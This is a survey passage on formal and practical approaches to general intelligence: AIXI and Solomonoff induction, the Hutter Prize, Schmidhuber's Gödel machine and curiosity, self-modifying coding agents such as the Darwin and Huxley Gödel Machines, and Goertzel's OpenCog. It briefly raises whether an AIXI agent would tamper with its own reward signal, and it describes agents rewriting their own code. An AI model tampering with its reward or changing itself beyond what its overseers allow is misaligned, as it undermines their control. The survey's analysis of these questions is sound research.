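A program's length depends on the machine *U* that runs it, just as the same task takes more code in one programming language than in another. On a different machine, the program for the long formula might take 12 bits and the program for 2*k* might take 20. The predictor would then assign a 99.6% probability to 58 following 8.

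*Universal Intelligence* replies that any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translator program. Changing machines therefore lengthens a program by at most the length of the translator, which is small for "reasonable" machines. Whether it is small enough depends on the amount of data. A translator of 100,000 bits would be negligible for a gigabyte of Wikipedia, which the best compressors reduce to about 886 million bits. For four numbers, or for an ARC puzzle with three worked examples, it can be larger than the data itself. The theory therefore gives the least guidance when an agent has to infer a new rule from very little experience, which is the ability Chollet wanted to measure.

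The problem is worse for an agent that acts, which is the subject of Jan Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). A predictor with a bad machine makes some extra mistakes and then recovers, but an agent might never recover. For example, on some machines, one of the shortest programs describes a world where sitting still earns a small steady reward and any other action leads to hell. AIXI with such a machine may sit still forever and never find out that the belief is false, because it never tries anything else. The definition of a universal machine doesn't exclude such cases, so the reply depends on a person deciding which machines are "reasonable".

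*Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical survey of the theory, cites the "no free lunch" results in machine learning and concludes that there is no universal learning method. On this view, a method learns well only if it already contains assumptions that suit its data. Solomonoff's prior also contains assumptions, some of which come from the choice of machine.

### An agent outside its world

Another objection is that AIXI isn't part of the world it acts in. In Hutter's formal description, the agent and the environment are two separate machines that exchange actions, observations and rewards, but neither can reach the other's working memory. A real robot's computer is part of the world, so it can overheat and someone can unplug it. The objection also has a logical form. AIXI considers only environments that a program can compute, and no program can compute AIXI, so its hypotheses don't include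 a world that contains AIXI.

Hutter raised some of the practical difficulties himself. In 2012 he imagined one of Honda's humanoid robots with AIXI as its brain. The robot would start with essentially no knowledge of the world, and without a teacher it would run out of battery. He asked whether it would tamper with its own reward signal, much as a person might take drugs, and answered that it probably wouldn't, because dying would reduce its long-term reward. But AIXI would have to learn this without having died. He left open whether AIXI has a model of itself.

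His more general reply is that AIXI is a theory or definition rather than an algorithm. Any approximation someone builds will be an ordinary program, which other programs can in principle model. This answers the logical objection but not the practical one, because an approximation that copies AIXI's separation from its environment will also overlook threats to its own hardware. The objection matters much less for pure prediction, since a program that guesses the next word of a finished text doesn't change the text by guessing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) continues work on the theory with a framework for agents that have to learn alongside one another, and it still includes Solomonoff's weighted mixture of programs.

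### What it would take to run AIXI

No computer, however fast, can calculate Solomonoff's prior. Finding every program that produces a given sequence would require running them all. Some run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them in advance. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that eventually approach the right values, but there is no way to know how close they are.

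A deeper reason is that a universal predictor, which should eventually learn every pattern that a program can generate, can't itself be a program. *Solomonoff induction* traces this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any predictor that is a program, one can write another program that runs it, looks at its guess for the next bit and outputs the opposite. The predictor is wrong about every bit of the resulting sequence, even though the sequence is computable.

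Hutter's first remedy was AIXI*tl*, a version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long that take at most *t* units of time per step. It first checks all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their expected reward. At each step it runs all of these programs. Each outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, it does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

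Each step takes time proportional to 2^*l* × *t*. For programs of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text), 2^*l* is roughly 10³⁰¹. Checking the proofs beforehand usually takes even longer, because a proof about a program tends to be longer than the program. Hutter compares the method to monkeys typing until one of them writes Shakespeare.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presented MC-AIXI-CTW, the first version of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. It replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller set of decision trees that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. Context tree weighting averages over an enormous number of these trees with little computation, and still gives simpler trees more weight. MC-AIXI-CTW also samples possible futures at random instead of searching all of them.

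*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) tests the agent on nine small tasks. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent earns 10 points for opening the door to the gold and loses 100 for opening the other. It can also listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point and gives the correct door 85% of the time. In a harder version, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and open a door only while standing. Hutter reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without anyone giving it the rules.

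The breadth is impressive for 2010, but the tasks were easy in other ways. In noughts and crosses, for example, the opponent moved at random. The agent's main theoretical guarantee covers only worlds where a limited stretch of recent history determines the chances of what comes next and no mistake is permanent. To make AIXI practical to run, its designers had to give up the universality that was the reason for building it. In 2012 Hutter wrote that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games. DeepMind's Atari programs achieved much of this within a few years, but they used neural networks rather than an approximation of AIXI.

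### A prize for compressing Wikipedia

In 2006 Hutter started a prize for compressing text, as another way to encourage progress towards general intelligence. Contestants must shrink a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia so that a program can restore every character. Anyone who beats the record by some percentage wins that percentage of a nominal €500,000. In April 2026 the Hutter Prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, listed a record of 110,793,128 bytes, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024.

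The prize is based on the idea that compression and prediction are the same skill. Arithmetic coding uses a predictor's probabilities to encode a text as a file whose length in bits is almost exactly the predictor's total log loss. To restore the text, the decompressor makes the same predictions and uses the file to correct them. The digits of π are an extreme case. They look random, but someone who recognises them can replace thousands of digits with a short program and can also predict the next digit.

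To connect prediction with understanding, the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* page uses a passage about web documents with twelve words removed. A reader who knows no English can guess a few of them by matching patterns, since "HTML" and "XML" appear before "documents" earlier in the passage. Filling the gap before "types" requires counting the two types that follow, and other gaps require knowledge of the subject. Hutter concludes that a program that restores missing words as well as a person does has the same understanding.

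The weak point is that the contest scores total file size. Most of the savings can come from spelling, grammar and stock phrases, while predicting a word that requires inference may save only a few bits out of 886 million. The record is about 0.89 bits per character, which falls within Shannon's estimates of 0.6 to 1.3 for human readers, so it is unclear whether the compressors have reached human level. The comparison is also inexact because about a quarter of the Wikipedia file is tables, links and code rather than prose. The record fell by only about 5% between 2019 and 2024.

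Hutter's theory is holistic, but his prize treats compressing Wikipedia, a seemingly narrow task, as a measure of general intelligence. This makes sense within the theory, where an agent's knowledge of the world is in its predictor and planning is a search that uses the predictions. However, the prize tests only prediction. A perfect compressor of Wikipedia would have no goals and would never choose an action. It might also do badly on other data, whereas Solomonoff's predictor is universal because it can handle any computable sequence. Hutter expects a compressor that learns its rules from the text to do well on other texts too.

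Hutter deliberately left out pictures, sound and video. Including them, he writes, would mean that "most of the compression would be about modeling physics rather than cognition". He agrees here with the people who doubted that speech and vision lead to reasoning, but he thinks text is different because it already contains so much human thought. He cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that someone can come to understand the world through language.

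The rules also limit which methods can win. The decompressor's size counts toward the total, since otherwise a contestant could hide the whole text inside it and submit an empty file. A trained neural network's weights also count, and in a large network they may take up more space than the text. A contestant can instead submit an untrained network, which takes little code to describe, and have it predict each piece of the text before training on it. Large networks have achieved the best compression this way, but they are too slow for the contest, which allows one processor core, no graphics chips and less than 10 gigabytes of memory. The prize therefore rewards learning a lot from one gigabyte of text, whereas developers of language models have mostly improved them with more data and computing power.

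### Testing the theory on neural networks

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), which Hutter co-wrote, applied his reasoning to large language models. It used the predictions of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight DeepMind model trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. Chinchilla reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. It reduced recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

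These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so under the prize's rules a gigabyte of photographs would become a file of more than 140 gigabytes. The result is still informative about prediction, because a model trained mainly on text found regularities in pixels and sound that engineers hadn't built into formats designed for them. It is weaker evidence of transfer as defined earlier, because PNG and FLAC are simple hand-written programs. The proper comparison would be with the same network trained on something other than text. Good compression of speech also doesn't mean that the model understood what the speakers were talking about.

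*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) tried to train networks towards Solomonoff's ideal directly. The researchers ran programs on universal Turing machines and trained networks to predict the output. Solomonoff's method searches through programs each time it makes a prediction. With a network, the heavy computation happens during training, and the trained network can then adapt quickly to a new sequence. The researchers concluded that this kind of data is valuable for training and can lead networks to learn universal strategies for prediction. But Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't apply to a finite network trained on a finite sample of programs, and Putnam's argument implies that such a network will fail to predict some computable sequence.

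Both papers are part of a growing effort to explain why deep learning works with Solomonoff's theory, and *Solomonoff induction* cites three further examples from 2025. If that explanation is right, a network learning to reason needs data in which reasoning improves the predictions, and training that can find the programs that make those better predictions. Like AIXI, it doesn't need a component for reasoning.

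## Schmidhuber's approach: systems that improve their own learning

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who once supervised Marcus Hutter as a postdoctoral researcher, bases his plan for general intelligence on a system that learns to learn better. In *Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a March 2016 interview with InfoQ, he repeated an aim he had held since the 1980s, to build an AI smarter than himself so that he could retire. He said this "requires more than plain deep learning" and calls for algorithms that improve both their performance on a task and the way they learn, and then improve the way they make those improvements. He calls such algorithms self-referential because they work on themselves.

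Schmidhuber had good reason to value plain deep learning, because his group had been developing LSTM (long short-term memory) since the early 1990s. LSTM is a recurrent neural network, meaning it feeds its earlier results back into itself, and it can use inputs from many steps earlier. Around 2007 it began to beat older methods in speech recognition, and by 2015 Google was offering it to more than a billion smartphone users. Google also used it for translation and for reading text aloud. Schmidhuber predicted that existing methods, with minor extensions, would produce superhuman results in many fields. His doubt is about how the networks are trained. A recurrent network can in principle run any program, with its weights as the program, but a fixed procedure written by people has to find those weights.

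In his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber distinguishes self-improvement from transfer. With transfer, engineers can take a network that has learned to classify images from 100 databases and retrain only its top layer on a new database. The network learns the new images very quickly, but its learning algorithm stays the same. In what he calls meta-learning, the system can inspect and change any part of its learning algorithm, see what happens, and use the result to make a better one.

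### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The program starts with two parts. One deals with the world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the whole program, including the proof searcher. To make such proofs possible, the designers supply axioms that describe what each instruction does to the hardware, what they know about the environment, and the program's own starting code. They also supply a utility function, which defines the machine's goal. It is usually the total reward the machine can expect in the rest of its life:

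$$u=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\Big]$$

Here *r*(τ) is the reward at time τ, *t* is the present and *T* is the end of the machine's life. The 𝔼 averages over the ways the environment might respond. The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher writes a candidate rewrite, a program that would replace some or all of the machine's code.
2. It tries to derive from the axioms that running this rewrite at a particular moment gives higher utility than leaving the code alone.
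3. If it finds a proof in time, the machine runs the rewrite. Otherwise the searcher goes on to other proofs and other candidates.

Comparing each rewrite with leaving the code alone helps the machine avoid short-sighted changes, because the value of leaving the code alone includes any better rewrite the machine would find later if it kept searching. Suppose a rewrite would double the machine's reward but delete the code that would have found a tenfold improvement the next day. Waiting would be worth more, so the machine couldn't prove that the rewrite was better unless its axioms were wrong. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for any alternative. For the same reason, the machine can change its utility function only if the change is an improvement according to the old one.

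Schmidhuber had good reason to ask for proof rather than a trial, because his machine has one life and can't restart the world. Testing a way of behaving to the end would use up that life, whereas a proof can predict the outcome in advance.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. If the searcher finds no proof, the machine runs its original code forever, and the time spent searching is wasted. Some useful proofs should be short, because the machine only has to show which option is better, not calculate the value of either. It may easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time needed to make the change. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent should be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying to work out the perfect route. But even this proof needs axioms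 about shops and hunger, and for most improvements to a learning system nobody has written down the relevant facts.

Finding longer proofs takes too much time. The searcher tries programs that generate proofs and halves a program's share of the running time for every extra bit of length, as Solomonoff's prior does with its weights. If a 10-bit program needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the whole search takes one or two million steps. A 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen characters of text, gets roughly 1 part in 10³⁰ of the running time. Theorists count the search as optimal because this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof, but no computer could complete a search that long. The machine could in principle rewrite its proof searcher to be faster, but the slow original would first have to find a proof that the rewrite is an improvement.

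Schmidhuber acknowledged this problem on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He explained that the overhead of proof search matters less as problems get larger, but everyday problems are small by comparison. His group therefore also worked on recurrent networks, which have no guarantee of optimality but are much more practical.

Faster computers would not remove the limit Gödel discovered. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, who argues that people couldn't do much in such a case either. The reply is weak, because people constantly adopt improvements without proof. A programmer, for example, adds a feature, tries it, and keeps it if it helps.

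### Curiosity as compression progress

A system that is supposed to keep improving also needs something to learn when nobody has set it a task. Schmidhuber proposes to reward it for *compression progress*, the number of bits it saves by learning:

$$r_{\text{curiosity}}=C_{\text{before}}(h)-C_{\text{after}}(h)$$

Here *h* is everything the system has observed so far. *C* is the length of the code needed to store *h* using the system's predictions, measured both before and after it learned something. As with Hutter's compression prize, better predictions mean a shorter code.

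Suppose a lamp flashes 1,000 times, alternating between red and green. A system that has not learned the pattern gives each colour a probability of one half, so storing the flashes takes 1,000 bits. After some learning, it gives the right colour a probability of 0.9 each time. The code shrinks to 152 bits, and the system receives a reward of 848, the number of bits saved. Raising the probability to 0.99 shrinks the code to 14.5 bits and adds a reward of 137.5. Almost no reward remains after that, so the lamp becomes boring. A lamp that flashes at random is boring from the start, because the code takes 1,000 bits however long the system studies the flashes.

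The formula therefore rewards a system for finding patterns that it hasn't yet learned but can. A reward for surprise alone would keep it watching the random lamp. But the system can measure its progress only after learning, so it still has to predict where progress is likely.

Schmidhuber sees the history of science as compression progress. Kepler's discovery that the planets move on ellipses replaced long tables of positions with a short rule. Newton explained the planets and falling objects with the same law, and Einstein accounted for the remaining errors. Hutter left pictures and video out of his prize to avoid rewarding models of physics, but Schmidhuber treats discovering physics as a prime example of thought. However, the number of bits saved is a poor measure of how much reasoning a discovery took. A robot with a camera could save far more bits by learning that walls stay the same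 colour than by working out why a door won't open.

### Inventing tasks and combining skills

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a procedure for training a general problem solver, based on playful curiosity. Infants seem to invent small tasks for themselves and lose interest once they can do them. Similarly, PowerPlay searches for a new task and a change to the solver at the same time. It accepts the pair only if the old solver can't do the task and the new solver can, while still being able to do everything the old one had learned. It then repeats the search from the new solver.

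The search favors whatever is quickest to find and check. An early task might be to copy an input. Once the solver can copy any input, the search has to find a different task, perhaps detecting whether a picture contains a black pixel. Doing an old task with less time or memory also counts as a new task. Schmidhuber expects searching for both tasks and solutions to be easier than searching for solutions alone, because the program can choose a problem it is nearly able to solve.

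Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one. PowerPlay prevents this by checking the old skills, which can take most of the running time. Schmidhuber suggests dividing the solver into parts, so that a change to one part requires retesting only the skills that use it.

The three conditions don't ensure that a task is useful to anyone. Trivial tasks are endless, and preferring whatever is quickest to find favours them. The main safeguard is that once a solver generalises well, whole families of trivial tasks soon become inadmissible. Schmidhuber hopes that skills learned in play will help with problems set from outside, as they seem to in children.

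Schmidhuber's *One Big Net For Everything* (2018) combines PowerPlay with his earlier *On Learning to Think* (2015). The 2015 paper describes an agent with two recurrent networks, a world model that predicts what the agent will observe and a controller that chooses its actions. In his 1990 planning systems, the controller depended on the quality of the model's predictions. In 2015 he connected the networks in both directions, so the controller could learn which parts of the model to use and which to ignore. For example, a model that can't predict exactly where a ball will land may still have learned that walls stop balls, and the controller can use that knowledge.

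In 2018 he merged the two networks into one, called ONE. Suppose ONE can already steer a robot to a door and now has to learn to pick up a cup. The training program makes a copy of ONE and trains the copy by trial and error, for example by changing weights at random and keeping the changes that work. The copy may learn to pick up the cup but forget how to steer the robot to the door. The program then trains the original on recordings of the copy picking up the cup and of earlier versions of ONE steering the robot to the door. An extra input specifies which task ONE should do.

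This last stage uses the small weight adjustments described earlier, which are much more efficient than trial and error and don't require the robot to move. ONE also learns to predict what happened in every stored trial, including the failures. Because the network has limited room, the training pushes it to use the same connections for what the skills have in common, such as judging distance. Schmidhuber thought this sharing might greatly speed up the learning of related skills.

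ONE assumes that skills transfer between tasks, so Schmidhuber rejects the claim that learning one task can't help with others. Each skill can be narrow, as long as the same network has to learn them all. The procedure for copying and retraining stays fixed, which makes ONE less self-referential than the Gödel machine and far easier to build.

### Testing instead of proving

Schmidhuber built learners that tested changes to themselves before he proposed the Gödel machine. His success-story algorithm lets a learner modify itself and checks from time to time whether it has been collecting reward faster since each change. If not, it undoes the change. He considered this much less powerful in theory than proving that a change would help, but it ran on real computers.

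According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no feasible version of the Gödel machine could be built until the arrival of powerful language-model agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools and act over many steps. A random change to a program usually breaks it, but a language model trained on code can propose changes that a programmer might have made.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement for proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. For example, a tool for running tests, which seems useful to a coding agent, may confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tries a change and measures the result.

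The system started with one simple agent, which used Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. In each of the 80 rounds that followed, the system picked an agent from its archive, and another language model, OpenAI's o1, studied a task the agent had failed and suggested a general improvement. The agent then edited its own code to make that change. The new version took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

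The choice of parent favours high scores and agents with few offspring. The weight for an agent that solves a fraction α of the tasks and has *n* working offspring is:

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that scores 50% and has nine offspring has a weight of 0.05, nearly the same as the 0.047 for an agent that scores 20% and has no offspring. The system can therefore return to a weak agent whose unusual design may be useful later. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents.

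On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects, the score rose from 20% to 50%. The useful changes included viewing a file by line, replacing a short piece of text instead of the whole file, and making several attempts and choosing the best. The researchers also ran weaker versions of the system, and tested all of them on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages:

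| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| System always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| System always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made all the changes, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Most of the gain therefore came from letting a language model redesign a coding agent many times and keeping the good designs. At most 11 points came from agents getting better at changing themselves. Removing the archive had a larger effect, reducing the gain to 3 points.

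The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best agent using the same tasks on which they report its performance. On Polyglot, the winner scored 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full set, still more than double the starting agent's 14.2%. The improvements partly carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only about one point when the researchers replaced the model used in the search with either Claude model.

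The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, question this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026, first released in October 2025). They judge an agent by its whole *clade*, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants, and estimate the agent's potential as the share of tests that the clade has passed.

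Suppose agent A passes 6 tests out of 10, but its two offspring pass 2 and 1. A's clade, which consists of A and its offspring, has passed 9 out of 30 tests, or 30%. Agent B passes 4 out of 10, but its offspring pass 6 and 8, so its clade has passed 60%. The Darwin Gödel Machine tends to choose A if it compares only the agents' own scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favors B, but it chooses partly at random so that it also explores lines it has hardly tested. It can also stop testing an agent after a few failures and use the time to test a more promising one.

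Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true potential of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, and that searching for proofs takes no time. Schmidhuber designed the original machine to handle a single life and a search that takes time, and these assumptions remove both difficulties. The actual system can also only estimate each clade's potential, so the theorem supports its design but doesn't guarantee its results.

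The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50% for SICA, a lead of two to four tasks. SICA is a self-improving agent that always lets the best agent make the next change, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). More impressively, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 2.38 times fewer processor-hours. Wang and colleagues also report "human-level" performance on a related test, SWE-bench Lite, but they didn't compare their agent with human programmers. They mean that it matched the best verified agents designed by people.

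Scores have kept rising. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system that scored 78.3% on a 60-task sample, but that system uses a different language model, so the score doesn't show that its method of self-improvement is better.

SWE-bench Verified has also lost credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that some of the problems had appeared in language models' training data. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. These flaws make the absolute scores less reliable, but they affect comparisons within one experiment less, because every agent uses the same model and faces the same tests. Better tools may still help a model use a memorised solution, so some of the gains may be less general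 than they look.

### How far self-improvement has come

Both machines improve the software around a language model but leave the model's weights unchanged. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing parent agents and deciding which agents to keep are also fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its training program and train a new model, but they left this out because of the cost. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, later systems can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. None of these systems improves its own learning in the open-ended way that Schmidhuber described in 2016.

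These experiments are also only weak evidence that self-improvement produces general reasoning. The starting agents' language models already enabled them to read a bug report, find the fault and write a correction, and self-improvement made better use of this ability. Schmidhuber had hoped that a system would become a general problem solver by improving itself, but researchers needed a fairly general problem solver before self-improvement worked on realistic software.

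AI companies now use language models in the research that produces the next models. This research can change the weights and training methods as well as the surrounding software. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

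Even if AI does a large share of the research, its improvement may not sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining. Suppose a 10% improvement in one model helps researchers add 5% to the next, which helps them add 2.5% to the one after. The gains add up to about 20% and then run out, unless people keep adding ideas or computing power. This could happen even if Claude led all of the research, because experiments would still take time and computers.

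## Goertzel's approach: many cognitive processes in one architecture

Schmidhuber's ONE trains every skill into a single network. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) with a 2005 book of that title, expects general intelligence to need several different ways of learning and reasoning that work on one shared memory. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), he points out that mathematical theories of intelligence, including Hutter's, mostly describe agents with impossible amounts of computing power. He asks which principles a system with limited computing power must follow.

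Goertzel calls his proposal *cognitive synergy*. In his account, a mind has separate kinds of memory for facts, skills, sights and events, goals, and what deserves attention. Each has its own learning process, which eventually has more combinations to search than it can handle. For example, a logic program with a thousand facts can pair them in about half a million ways, and every new conclusion adds more pairs. Goertzel proposes that when one process gets stuck this way, another can often help it continue.

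### Getting a stuck process moving

A process is stuck, in Goertzel's sense, if it sees no reliable step from the present situation to one that serves the system's goals much better. He turns this into a number between 0 and 1, which in simplified notation is:

$$\text{stuck}=1-\max_P\,\big(g\cdot c_g\cdot e\cdot c_e\big)$$

Here *P* is any pattern the process might bring about, such as a cup standing under a tap. The number *g* is how well the system meets its goals in the near futures that contain *P*, and *e* is the estimated probability that the process can bring *P* about with the time and memory it has. The two *c*'s are the system's confidence in *g* and *e*. If the best available pattern has values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, their product is 0.18, so the process is stuck to a degree of 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

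Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. Suppose that in 100 situations, only logic is stuck in 30, only evolutionary search in 25, both in 10 and neither in 35. If a process is either stuck or not, the synergy index is (30 + 25) / 100, or 0.55. Goertzel's full index is a weighted average over degrees of being stuck.

The index measures the opportunity for help, not the help itself. Two programs on separate computers that never exchanged anything could also score 0.55, and their owner could run both and take whichever answer came first. Goertzel's idea requires more than this, because one process has to continue from the other's half-finished work. He expresses it as a comparison of costs. If *A* is stuck, it should often be much cheaper to translate its problem into *B*'s terms, let *B* do the work and translate the result back:

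$$\text{cost}(A\to B)+\text{cost}(B\text{ works})+\text{cost}(B\to A)\;\ll\;\text{cost}(A\text{ works})$$

In his example, a system has concluded that Bob is nice and needs to find out whether Bob is helpful. Suppose logic would take 1,000 steps and evolutionary search would take 100. If translating the problem for evolutionary search and translating the result back take 20 steps each, switching methods takes only 140 steps in total. The two processes have to be similar enough that translation takes few steps, but not so similar that they get stuck on the same problems.

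Goertzel suggests that people take such detours between conscious and unconscious thought. For example, someone may give up trying to recall a name, then remember it an hour later. But he offers the inequality as a conjecture, and calls his arguments about synergy in his own software "hand-wavy". His later overview, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), still presents it as a proposal.

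### One graph for facts and programs

Goertzel has been building such systems since the 1990s. In 2008 he and his collaborators released much of their code as OpenCog, and other programmers added to it. OpenCog was hard to use and scale, and it ran far more slowly than neural networks on graphics chips. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues redesigned it almost from scratch and describe the successor in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023).

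Both systems are based on the *Atomspace*, a large graph whose nodes and links the developers call Atoms. Unlike links in an ordinary graph, which join two nodes, links in the Atomspace can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links. To store "Maria doubts that the shop is open", the system links "shop" to "open" and then links Maria to that link. Atoms can also have numbers attached, such as the probability that a statement is true.

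Several processes read and change this graph. The main ones are:

| Process | What it does | How it can help the others |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) | Draws uncertain conclusions from facts and observations | Uses past experience to guide the search for procedures |
| MOSES | Evolves small programs, expanding each from a simple seed | Finds new patterns when a chain of inference gets stuck |
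| Economic Attention Allocation (ECAN) | Spreads importance from each Atom to the Atoms linked to it | Reduces the number of inferences PLN has to explore |
| Pattern mining | Finds small patterns in the graph and grows them | Tries extensions that PLN and MOSES have missed |
| Concept formation | Groups or blends existing concepts into new ones | Allows shorter chains of inference and shorter programs |

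ECAN also determines the system's working memory, which consists of the Atoms whose short-term importance exceeds a threshold. ECAN directs the other processes to important Atoms, and they in turn raise the importance of any Atom that proves useful.

Hyperon adds a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are part of the Atomspace. MeTTa programs work by matching patterns. For example, the Atomspace might contain the fact that Plato is human and the rule that if *x* is human, *x* is mortal. A query matches the rule's condition to the fact by setting *x* to Plato, and returns "Plato is mortal".

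The same matching can run in either direction. One sample program defines a frog as something that croaks and eats flies, states that all frogs are green, and records that Fritz croaks and eats flies. MeTTa answers "true" when asked whether Fritz is green, and finds Fritz when asked for something green. The graph contains nothing about Sam, so when asked whether Sam is green, MeTTa returns the open question of whether Sam croaks and eats flies, rather than "false". Another process could then take up that question, as synergy requires.

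Goertzel had long thought that AI researchers should resist the temptation to invent programming languages. The developers created one anyway because they wanted the system to be able to examine and rewrite its own reasoning methods. Rules written in Python would have been outside the graph, where PLN couldn't reason about them. This flexibility also causes trouble. One programmer had used a comma to mean a pair, and the code broke when the matching function began to treat commas as combining queries.

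### Making coffee in a strange kitchen

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, mention a test proposed by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. A robot enters an ordinary American house and has to make coffee. In Goertzel's design, the work might go like this:

1. Neural networks process the camera images and report a white box, a glass jug and three buttons. The system adds these to the graph as Atoms.
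2. The goal of making coffee has high importance. ECAN spreads that importance to water, cups and heat, so the other processes start there and ignore most of what the robot knows.
3. PLN concludes from the jug that the box is probably a coffee machine. It then needs a way to start the machine, but no stored fact connects any of the buttons with starting. PLN is stuck.
4. Pattern mining searches the robot's records of other appliances and finds that the button beside a small light usually started them. Concept formation turns these buttons into a new concept, "start button".
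5. PLN uses the concept to pick a button. MOSES evolves short programs for the whole job and tries them in a simulation, where forgetting to put the jug in place does no damage.
6. The finished plan goes to the networks that control the robot's arms. They need all of it rather than one instruction at a time, because the best way to grip the jug depends on whether the robot will pour from it next.

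This example illustrates the design and isn't a record of a real run. The fourth step shows the advantage of a shared graph, because pattern mining can begin with the gap that PLN left, which concerns buttons and starting, instead of searching the robot's whole history for anything interesting.

The system in the example also needs to know a lot beforehand. Goertzel has thought since his youth that writing down all of a person's everyday knowledge by hand would be absurd, so the system has to fill the graph by learning. If the learning processes supply too few facts, or too many wrong ones, PLN will have little reliable knowledge to reason from, however well the parts cooperate.

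Speech and image recognition are components of this architecture, but Goertzel and colleagues don't expect reasoning to emerge from perception. They think neural networks already handle much of seeing and hearing well, and want to link these networks to symbols that describe a scene's structure.

### Why a half-built system may look useless

Some researchers believe that only a system well on its way to general intelligence could pass the coffee test, while others expect that a set of special-purpose programs could. Goertzel and Wigmore found the same disagreement about every test of partial progress they considered, and they suggest that the nature of general intelligence may explain it.

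If general intelligence needs ten components, a system with only eight might be badly impaired, and one with six or seven might hardly do anything. These numbers are only illustrative, but such a decline could happen because removing components also removes ways for them to interact. Ten components form 45 possible pairs and six form 15, so a system with 60% of the components has only a third of the pairs.

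Goertzel and Wigmore then add a stronger assumption, "tricky cognitive synergy", which is that on any single task, a program much simpler than those six components will outperform them. They had found with OpenCog that a component is harder to build when it has to cooperate with many others than when it works alone. If they are right, a narrow program will do better than a half-built general one on any test of partial progress. They conclude that developers shouldn't worry too much about getting impressive intermediate results, since a partly built system, like two thirds of a human brain, may not be much use.

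This may be true, but it makes failure hard to detect, because a project on the wrong path would produce weak results for years, just like one on the right path. Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledge that they have proved nothing, and write that they would celebrate a good measure of partial progress.

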